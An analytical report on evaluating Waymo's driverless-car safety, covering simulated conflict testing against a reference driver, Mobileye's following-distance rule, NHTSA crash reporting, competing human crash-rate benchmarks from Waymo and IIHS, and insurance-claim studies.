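The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprise until it is complete. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a car ahead that suddenly brakes hard. People react quickly to this, but they take longer to react to a situation that builds up slowly. If a were 0.4 seconds and b were 0.6 (invented values), the driver would respond after 0.7 seconds to a surprise that takes half a second to develop, and after 1.6 seconds to one that takes two seconds. Lowering a makes the reference driver faster and the test stricter. Waymo uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

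According to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the reference driver then takes evasive action by increasing its braking at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum. Waymo also simulates swerves to the left and right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out, so this too makes the reference driver harder to match.

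Waymo then runs the new software through the same conflicts and counts all collisions and, separately, those with a high enough estimated chance of serious injury. The minimum is 5% for a crash between vehicles, 10% for one involving an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, and 1.5% for one involving a child on foot. The software has to do at least as well as the reference driver on both counts within each group of similar conflicts. This partly meets Koopman's demand that a good average shouldn't hide a risk hot spot.

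Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested its software on more than 13,000 such conflicts in 35 groups. Nearly half involved pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but they don't give the number of collisions for either driver, so readers can't tell by how much.

Waymo is more open about what its set of conflicts had missed. During road tests, safety drivers sometimes took over from the software, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Of 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, 106 were of a kind that the set didn't contain. Many involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing kinds, but a quarter is a lot to miss after a systematic search. This supports the argument by Nolte and colleagues that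 nobody can list everything that happens on an open road.

The test also leaves out sensor failures, conflicts that the car starts, and second collisions, such as another car hitting the Waymo after it swerves into the next lane. A car that drove past stopped school buses could still pass the test. Waymo covers some of these gaps with other tests, including simulations that run new software on its recorded road driving.

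The best-known results of the method come from reconstructions of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 conflicts from those crashes, replacing the person who had to respond with either Waymo's software or the reference driver. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference driver, so it left less than half as much risk. It also did better than the reference driver in every event.

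SAE International scheduled the paper for publication in April 2026, but it appears to be a study from 2022, when Kusano and colleagues already quoted the 84% figure. So it is evidence about how an earlier version of Waymo's software handled 16 suburban conflicts, and shouldn't count as a new test of the cars now on the road.

### End-to-end and structured systems

These tests assess only what the car does, without examining how the planner makes decisions. Specialists disagree about whether that is enough, most sharply over end-to-end systems. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, which they claim are capable of humanlike reasoning.

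Supporters of end-to-end training argue that separate modules fail to pass on some information, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder. They expect end-to-end training to help most with rare events, because nobody can write a rule for each one, while a network trained on enough driving might recognise a new event as similar to earlier ones.

There is some evidence for this, within limits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) credit Wayve with showing that a large model can drive in a new city without extra training if the city is similar enough to those it learned from. They say the model still needs recordings of local driving where traffic is very different. In their simulations, a planner trained in Boston reached its goal in 42% of scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. After practising in a simulator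 built from Singapore's map, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The planner received the positions of nearby vehicles rather than camera images, so it wasn't end-to-end, but any planner that learns by imitating people could have the same difficulty.

Waymo has replaced many small modules with a few large models so that its system learns what matters from data rather than from "brittle human priors", but it objects to letting a single network make the final decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He gave no test results, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company with the longest record.

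Waymo argues for structure mainly because it makes the system easier to check. Engineers can trace a mistake through the list of objects, and Waymo calls its onboard checking layer a "hard backstop" against dangerous paths. But that layer uses objects and road layout supplied by the main system, so it protects much better against bad plans than against bad perception. If the main system misses a cyclist, the layer may approve a path straight through her, which would be a common-cause failure.

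The designs are also more similar than the companies make them sound. If an end-to-end network also outputs a list of objects, engineers could add a checking layer like Waymo's. Experts still disagree about whether such outputs are reliable enough to overrule the network, since, as with Tesla's probes, the network may have based its decision on something other than those objects.

Benchmarks don't isolate the effect of a planner's structure. The planners in Wang and Jiang's comparison also differ in sensors, size and training data, and they are research models. Isolating the effect would require training both designs on the same recordings with the same sensors, then testing them in the same traffic. Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates can't isolate it either, because the companies differ in so many other ways.

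### A rule for following distance

A checking layer needs rules precise enough for a computer to apply. Mobileye proposed a set of them in its formal model of 2017, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They define when a car is dangerously close to another and what it must then do, whether the path came from a network or from hand-written code. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

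d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car takes r seconds to respond, accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes at only b, the minimum required. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

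Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. If the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it covers 10.25 metres before braking and another 55.1 while braking. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres. The safe distance between them is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

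The distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, it falls to 22 metres. Whoever sets these numbers decides how much risk to accept, because a car that allows for every conceivable emergency leaves gaps so large that other drivers keep moving into them.

As long as the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance and brakes when it should can't run into the car in front. This is a mathematical guarantee, which no crash record could provide, but it applies to the distances and speeds that perception reports. Suppose the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the software measures 20. The true safe distance is then about 51 metres, but the rear car's software calculates 40. If the front car brakes fully and the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the rear car hits the stopped car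 at about 21 mph, even though it followed the rule using the speed it measured. If perception misses the front car altogether, the software can't calculate a safe distance to it.

Mobileye's rules also require a car to drive carefully where its view is blocked, in case someone is hidden there. This would help with the pedestrian behind the van, provided the software can identify which parts of the street it can't see. The guarantee covers only crashes the car would be responsible for, so a car that obeys every rule can still be hit from behind at a red light, as happened in the first fatal crash involving a Waymo.

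### Checking the simulator against the road

A company can only trust a simulated pass if the car would behave the same way on a real road. Waymo tests this before each launch by repeating about 70 of the simulated conflicts on a track with the same software. Kusano and colleagues say the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and that in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it didn't slow down sooner. Both conditions are sensible because they favor simulators that overstate the risk of a collision over ones that understate it. But the first compares only total collisions, so a simulator could meet it while predicting collisions in the wrong conflicts.

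The sample of 70 is also small. Even if it had been random and the simulator had been right about every conflict in it, the simulator could still be wrong on 4% of the 13,000 conflicts, or more than 500, by the zero-failure reasoning used earlier for miles. The sample isn't random, because a car can safely hit only soft targets. The track tests therefore use mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, while just over half of the conflicts involve vehicles.

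Waymo also ran the whole set about ten times with the same software, and the collision results in each group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of the group's conflicts. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but its results could still be inaccurate.

Published comparisons of simulation with real driving cover mostly mild events. *Sim2Val* (2025) took recordings from road tests of an end-to-end system, replayed the first two seconds of each event, and let the system drive the next eight in simulation. Measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane agreed closely with the road tests. This is encouraging for junctions, bends and ordinary stops, but it is much weaker evidence about emergencies, when tyres slide and people act unexpectedly.

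How the simulator draws the scene can also affect test results, particularly for a system that drives from camera images. *RECAST* (2026) tested a single planner several times with the other vehicle in the same initial state, changing only the method of drawing that vehicle, and the outcomes differed. A crash or a successful stop in such a test might therefore result from how the vehicle was drawn rather than from the planner.

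Outside researchers can test public planners in public simulators and use driving data that Waymo has released, but they can't run Waymo's or Tesla's own software. Testing a research planner on the road is also hard. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that it did not do so under controlled conditions because traffic at a real junction never repeats itself and staging it could endanger other people. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoided these problems by using a small-scale platform, which is safer but very different from a car in city traffic.

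As a result, the companies grade most of their own tests. Waymo uses a separate AI reviewer to find bad driving, and says that without a rigorous one its software would risk "grading its own homework", but Waymo also built the reviewer. Regulators could do some of the grading. When Kusano and colleagues wrote, a United Nations body was drafting guidelines that would make scenario tests part of certification. It had already published a Japanese model of a competent driver, which a regulator could use in place of Waymo's own model.

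An auditor could check a company's simulator without access to its network. The auditor could choose conflicts the company hadn't seen, have it submit its simulated results, and then stage the same conflicts on a track. If the car hit a mannequin that it had avoided in simulation, the company would have to explain why its simulator should be trusted for the thousands of conflicts that can't be staged.

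## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

A company can choose which simulation results to publish, but US regulators require it to report most crashes on public roads. Using those reports, Waymo estimated that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and IIHS estimated that they have 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Both estimates are uncertain mainly because nobody records every crash by human drivers or measures exactly how far people drive on the streets that Waymo's cars use.

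### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to learn quickly about possible defects in automated vehicles. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the system switched off just before the impact.

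A company has to report a crash even if its robotaxi didn't touch anything, such as when someone alleges that the robotaxi braked suddenly and made two other cars collide. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the account. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

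The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. A company now has five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, an airbag went off or a vehicle was towed. It reports less serious crashes monthly, and generally only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report a crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Earlier versions had no damage threshold.

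Under the new rule, a company must report a minor collision, such as one causing $500 of damage, if its robotaxi hit the other car but not if the other car hit the robotaxi. That makes sense for finding defects, but reports from after June 2025 could show fewer crashes in total, and a larger share in which the robotaxi hit another car, even if the robotaxis drove exactly as before. Waymo has therefore stopped comparing its total of damage and injury crashes with a human benchmark, since no human records follow such a rule. It expects no effect on its figures for crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, because companies still have to report all of those.

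The order runs for three years from April 2025, so this source of data will end in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### From reports to comparable crashes

NHTSA doesn't present its crash counts as rates, because companies don't have to disclose their mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company with many reports may simply have a large fleet.

Police records also leave out many crashes that a robotaxi company must report. People often don't call the police after a minor crash, sometimes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. Waymo's cars, by contrast, record even slight contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

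Repair costs and tows don't solve the problem. A light knock can break an expensive sensor, which pushes the damage above $1,000 and may leave the car unable to drive itself. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. The other vehicle usually hit the automated one, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Companies seem to tow many cars just to get them back to the depot.

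Teoh and colleagues at IIHS therefore read the reports one by one, starting with 1,692 from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions.

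For each of the remaining 736 incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They always counted incidents in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Sixty-four of those 159 incidents involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

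The result depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Driverless Waymo cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would make their crash rate 83% higher than the rate for human drivers in police records. Counting only the 64 definite or doubtful cases makes it 68% lower, and counting only the 25 definite cases would make it 88% lower. The first comparison is plainly unfair because it includes scratches, while the human rate includes only crashes serious enough for the police. The researchers counted the doubtful cases, which is less favourable to Waymo than leaving them out.

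The researchers' judgements also fit how often the reports mention police involvement, which was in 16% of the incidents they rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones. Since the police apparently were not involved in many of the crashes the researchers counted, Waymo's true rate of police-reported crashes may be even lower than they estimated.

As a partial check on the researchers' judgments, Jang had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to the crashes in IIHS's sample. The model judged 26.8% of them reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes increased in the same proportion, their count would rise from 64 to 79 and the reduction would be about 60% rather than 68%. The model also marked 7.5% of injury crashes as not reportable because the written descriptions omitted an injury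 that the company had entered elsewhere on the form. A researcher who relied on the descriptions alone could make the same mistake.

### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's comparison follows two peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. The first, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo now updates the comparison as NHTSA releases new crash data. Its latest result, 82% fewer injury crashes, is close to the first paper's, although Waymo has since changed how it calculates the human rate.

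| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same, without Atlanta |
| Human driving | Passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the streets its cars use | All vehicles in the whole urban area |
| Unreported human crashes | Adds an allowance to the injury rate | Adds no allowance |
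| Police-reportable crashes | Not a main result | 64, or 68% fewer (95% range: 60% to 75%) |
| Injury crashes | 183, against 1,024 expected (82% fewer) | 14, against 74 expected (81% fewer) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3, against 58 expected (95% fewer) | No separate comparison |

Both comparisons count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record covers only its own cars' crashes and miles, so it should be compared with the second rate. Using the first would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. Across the United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

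Waymo's 82% and IIHS's 81% are close, even though the two teams differed greatly in what they counted. Waymo counts any alleged injury to anyone in the crash, however minor, and finds 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars. IIHS excludes those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported and finds 0.28. Waymo's rate for human drivers, 3.77, is also about two and a half times IIHS's 1.49. Each team applied its own definition to both Waymo's cars and human drivers, so the percentages came out nearly the same. The periods differ too, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap between 0.67 and 0.28.

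### San Francisco's two human benchmarks

The teams disagree most about how often human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, 5.3 times IIHS's benchmark of 1.27.

Unreported crashes explain part of this difference. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Adjusting IIHS's benchmark for these crashes means dividing it by 0.68, which raises it from 1.27 to 1.87. The remaining difference is a factor of 3.6.

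The two benchmarks also describe different places. IIHS took its human mileage from federal tables for whole urban areas, which for San Francisco include Oakland. Waymo starts from the counties where its cars operate, and then gives more weight to the parts where they drive most. It divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and calculates

human benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

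Suppose that people in a city have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2 per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the weighted benchmark is 6.8, the rate people would have if they split their driving the same way.

This is a fairer comparison than a citywide average because people often hail rides in dense areas with more crashes. When Waymo introduced the weighting in 2024, it raised the combined injury benchmark for all its cities by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84. If the effect in San Francisco was similar, the difference in area and some smaller differences would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.8. But the weighting may have a larger effect in San Francisco. Waymo publishes the crashes and miles for each cell, so outside researchers could separate the two effects.

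One of the smaller differences comes from the federal mileage figures, which show 29% more driving in the San Francisco urban area in 2024 than in 2023, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting. Using the 2023 rate would reduce the unexplained factor from 3.6 to about 3.3.

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure for human drivers is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles. If streets that dangerous carried a tenth of the urban area's traffic, they would have about a third of its injury crashes, which seems possible for the centre of a dense city. But the benchmark depends on estimates of how far people drive in each small cell, and an estimate that is too low makes the human crash rate too high. An independent recalculation would be worthwhile, because San Francisco has only 30% of Waymo's miles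 but 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects human drivers to have.

The weighting leaves out the time of day, which could make the benchmark unfair to Waymo. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. In IIHS's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. If this is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, a fair benchmark would be higher.

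### How much the benchmark changes the result

The disagreement over San Francisco doesn't extend to every city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The last column shows IIHS's figures divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
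| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human benchmarks are almost identical once both are adjusted for unreported crashes. This may be partly luck, since differences in area and weighting could cancel out, but it counts against the suspicion that Waymo's method inflates the human rate everywhere. Readers who distrust the San Francisco figure can compare crashes in Phoenix and Los Angeles alone, where Waymo had about 110 injury crashes, 68% fewer than the 347 expected from its benchmark.

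In San Francisco, Waymo's reduction is 90% by its own benchmark, 64% by IIHS's with the allowance and 47% by IIHS's without it. Applying IIHS's human rates to Waymo's miles in all four cities gives an overall reduction of 68% with the allowance and 53% without it.

The 53% figure understates Waymo's advantage because it compares a broad count of Waymo's injuries, including minor complaints not reported to the police, with only the police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes. IIHS's own comparison counts injuries more consistently and finds a 76% reduction in San Francisco, though from only five Waymo crashes. But the allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that the true share may differ between cities. A reasonable reading is that Waymo's cars have at least 50% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and probably about two-thirds fewer. The 82% figure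 depends on the San Francisco benchmark.

The result for serious injuries is much less sensitive to errors in the human benchmark. Waymo counts these crashes only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it doesn't adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 such crashes over Waymo's miles, about 32 of them in San Francisco. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would still be about 35, and Waymo's three would be 91% fewer. Because Waymo has had so few serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction would run from about 75% to 98%. Waymo's count could still rise, because it leaves out crashes for which it hasn't yet obtained the police report.

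### Why IIHS's results differ between cities

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 71% in Los Angeles, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, too few for a meaningful comparison.

Waymo's cars had 1.10 police-reportable crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 1.16 in Los Angeles and 1.56 in San Francisco, while human drivers had 4.63, 4.01 and 2.40. The gap varies between cities more because of the human records than because of how Waymo's cars drove. San Francisco's low human rate seems to reflect how the police record crashes. Human drivers there and in Phoenix have nearly the same rate of injury crashes per mile, but these make up 53% of human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix. Waymo says that Californian police records systematically miss crashes with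 only property damage. Arizona also asks drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California, which adds minor crashes to Phoenix's total.

The reductions in injury crashes are much more similar across the cities, at 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco. These samples are small, with seven, two and five Waymo crashes respectively, but they suggest that the 35% figure for San Francisco understates Waymo's advantage there and that the 76% figure for Phoenix may overstate it.

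Pooling the cities could also have distorted IIHS's overall figure. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco supplied 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. The pooled human rate therefore describes a different mix of cities from the one Waymo drove in. To correct for this, multiply each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there:

(28.2 × 4.63) + (16.0 × 2.40) + (5.2 × 4.01) + (0.6 × 3.48) ≈ 192 crashes

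Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. Matching the years as well as the cities gives 69% fewer. The pooling made almost no difference because Phoenix's high human rate and San Francisco's low one happen to offset each other.

### Empty cars

IIHS's data allow a rough test of Koopman's objection about empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 (19%) caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 (45%) in which someone was in the car. If the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction IIHS calculated would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

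Jang finds that empty cars have a larger effect in data that also include other operators. Of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Applying Jang's shares to IIHS's result gives a reduction of about 70%. Both corrections are imperfect because cars with passengers may take different routes from those driving to a pick-up or a depot.

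Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also points to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars aren't the main reason for Waymo's results.

Empty miles also add to total driving when a robotaxi replaces someone's own car. Koopman told Zipper that roughly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. At that rate, each mile a passenger travels requires two miles of driving. On Waymo's figures, the trip would still involve 64% fewer injury crashes than if the passenger had driven. On the harshest benchmark, where the reduction per mile is 53%, it would involve only about 6% fewer. Conventional taxis also drive empty between passengers, so a comparison with them is more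 favorable to Waymo.

Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before they caused more crashes overall, which it considers unrealistic. The increase would actually have to be much larger. If robotaxis crash 80% less often per mile than human drivers, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human-driven mile before crashes rose.

### Freeways and fast roads

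Henry Liu's objection that people drive on faster roads than Waymo applies less to these studies than to a comparison with national averages, because both teams excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. Freeways accounted for 22% of human crashes in the areas IIHS studied, and Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in the years IIHS studied.

Other fast roads remain in the data. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. No one has human mileage by speed limit for these areas, so IIHS couldn't correct for this difference. Waymo's weighting should do better because it compares driving within the same half square mile, but an area that size can still contain a fast main road and quiet side streets.

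Excluding freeways makes the comparison fairer but narrower. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result and plans to publish one when it has enough. Its cars already carry passengers on freeways, and neither the 82% nor the 95% reduction applies to those miles. Freeways have no junctions or pedestrians, but mistakes there happen at much higher speeds, so a good record on city streets doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

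### Drunk and distracted drivers

The human benchmarks include people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively, and critics say a new technology should have to be safer than a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing today's driving with Waymo's, but people who always drive sober and attentively need a comparison with drivers like themselves when deciding whether to take a robotaxi.

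Waymo makes the second comparison in simulation, with its reference driver, but says it can't yet make it with crash rates. Police records identify many drunk drivers who crashed, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Professional drivers might be a reasonable substitute, though Waymo says public data on them are too limited. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Chen and Shladover compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise.

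A rough limit comes from assuming that impaired drivers accounted for half of all human injury crashes but drove almost no miles. Removing them would halve the benchmark, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 64%. Sober drivers would need a crash rate 82% below the human average to match Waymo's.

The objections reduce Waymo's advantage more when they are combined. With IIHS's human crash rates, including the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate is 68% lower than that of human drivers. Correcting for empty cars with IIHS's figures lowers the reduction to about 56%. If impaired drivers were responsible for a fifth of human injury crashes and drove few miles, removing them would lower it to about 44%. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes as well would leave only about 18%. A critic can therefore account for most of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes,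 but only by choosing the option less favourable to Waymo every time, including the assumption that people report every injury crash to the police.

### Who did the research

Waymo employees wrote the Kusano papers, but peer reviewers checked the method, and the crash counts come from reports that Waymo is legally required to file. Waymo also publishes its mileage by location and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

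Waymo revised its results in October 2024 and credited some of the changes to comments from two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. It began counting crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. In total, the revision added eight crashes to the injury count. In the same release, Waymo introduced the street weighting, which raised the human injury benchmark by 29%. Both changes were reasonable, though the first made Waymo's record look worse and the second made it look better.

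IIHS paid for its own study, and its researchers chose a different human benchmark and decided which crashes to include. They have some ties to Waymo, since Teoh and his co-author David Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. But they still published a reduction of only 35% for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% for injuries.

Both teams depend on Waymo for the wording of the crash reports. Jang identified 26 crashes in which the damage suggested that the automated vehicle had hit the other party. The language model, given only the company's description, classified only seven of them that way. Companies may describe crashes in ways that make their own cars look passive, which could mislead human readers too.

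The other is mileage, which no outsider measures. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for its injury rate to equal its own human benchmark, and about twofold for it to equal the strictest benchmark.

### The missing mileage of other operators

IIHS counted 32 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco and 25 by driverless Waymo cars, but without Cruise's mileage the researchers couldn't tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile. They couldn't compare Zoox's crash rate for the same reason. Zoox cars had 10 reportable crashes across all locations, with or without a supervisor.

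Identifying driverless crashes takes care because companies fill in NHTSA's crash report form differently. In the field for the type of driver, Waymo writes "none", while Cruise wrote that the operator was remote. A researcher who searched only for "none" in the crashes from 2021 to 2024 would find 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's, so a study meant to cover the whole industry would cover almost only Waymo. The form also doesn't distinguish a person who steers a car remotely from one who only gives it advice, so a crash listed as remote might have had a human driver.

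Without a company's mileage, researchers can study which kinds of crash it has, as Jang did with 2,450 incidents from every operator, but not how often it crashes. A company with a poor crash rate also has less reason to publish its mileage than a company with a good one. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence of its competitors' safety, and the companies that haven't published their mileage could be less safe than average.

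IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report their monthly mileage in each place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. It also wants injury categories that match those in police records, so researchers no longer have to read every report. Its president, David Harkey, said Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the present system couldn't track a large expansion. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements and that the industry's association has proposed a national data repository. In July 2026, the legislation was still stalled in Congress.

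## Insurance claims and types of crash

Other kinds of evidence avoid some of the problems with police records and missing mileage. Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and researchers can compare the types of crash that cars have without knowing how far the cars drove.

### Liability claims

Liability insurance covers the compensation a driver may owe for injuring someone or damaging their property. Insurers usually pay only if the driver they insure was at least partly responsible. A count of liability claims therefore leaves out most crashes in which the driver was blameless, while the crash rates from Waymo and IIHS include them.

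Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those percentages imply about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims for human drivers.

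The researchers matched human drivers to Waymo's cars by zip code. In an earlier study of 3.8 million miles, Swiss Re counted claims against private cars insured in the zip codes where Waymo operated and divided the total by an estimate of those cars' annual mileage. If 1,000 insured cars in a zip code drove 10,000 miles each and caused 30 property claims between them, the rate would be 3 claims per million miles, which is close to the human rate in both studies.

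Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that the mileage estimates in the earlier study may be inaccurate. The objection is reasonable, but even if people drove twice as far as estimated, the reductions in the larger study would still be 76% and 84%. People would have to drive more than eight times as far as estimated to eliminate the difference in property claims. The zip-code matching is also imprecise, because insurers record where car owners live, and owners may have many of their crashes elsewhere.

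The larger study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which often have driver-assistance features such as automatic braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This partly answers Koopman's complaint that the human average includes 20-year-old cars. His complaint about empty robotaxis is also weaker for liability claims, because people generally can't claim on their own liability insurance, so removing the driver doesn't remove a possible claimant. The complaint still applies to passengers, since an empty car has none who could claim.

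With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. The count could also still rise, because some claims arrive or settle long after the crash. Teoh and colleagues list only about 10 million driverless miles for Waymo by the end of 2023, so well over half of the study's 25.3 million miles were driven in 2024, the year it came out. Four more injury claims would lower the reduction from 92% to 76%, but it would take about 23 more to eliminate it.

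Waymo (2024) overstated the evidence when it called the study "robust evidence" that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its cars' collisions. Many collisions lead to no claim because the damage is trivial, and Waymo's cars have more than ten times as many reported crashes per mile as liability claims. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told Shaban that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers also pay for reasons other than responsibility. Waymo's recordings may help it defeat claims that an ordinary driver would lose, but people may also be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. Claims data also leave out traffic violations that cause no collision, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus.

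Gode was also one of the study's authors, as was Waymo's Trent Victor. Swiss Re's part in the study makes it more credible than one by Waymo alone. But the claims records are private, so outsiders can't recalculate the study's results the way they can recalculate Waymo's crash rates from public reports.

### The mix of crash types

In a preprint dated November 2026, Jang examines which types of crash automated cars have when they crash. The analysis doesn't need mileage data, so it covers every operator.

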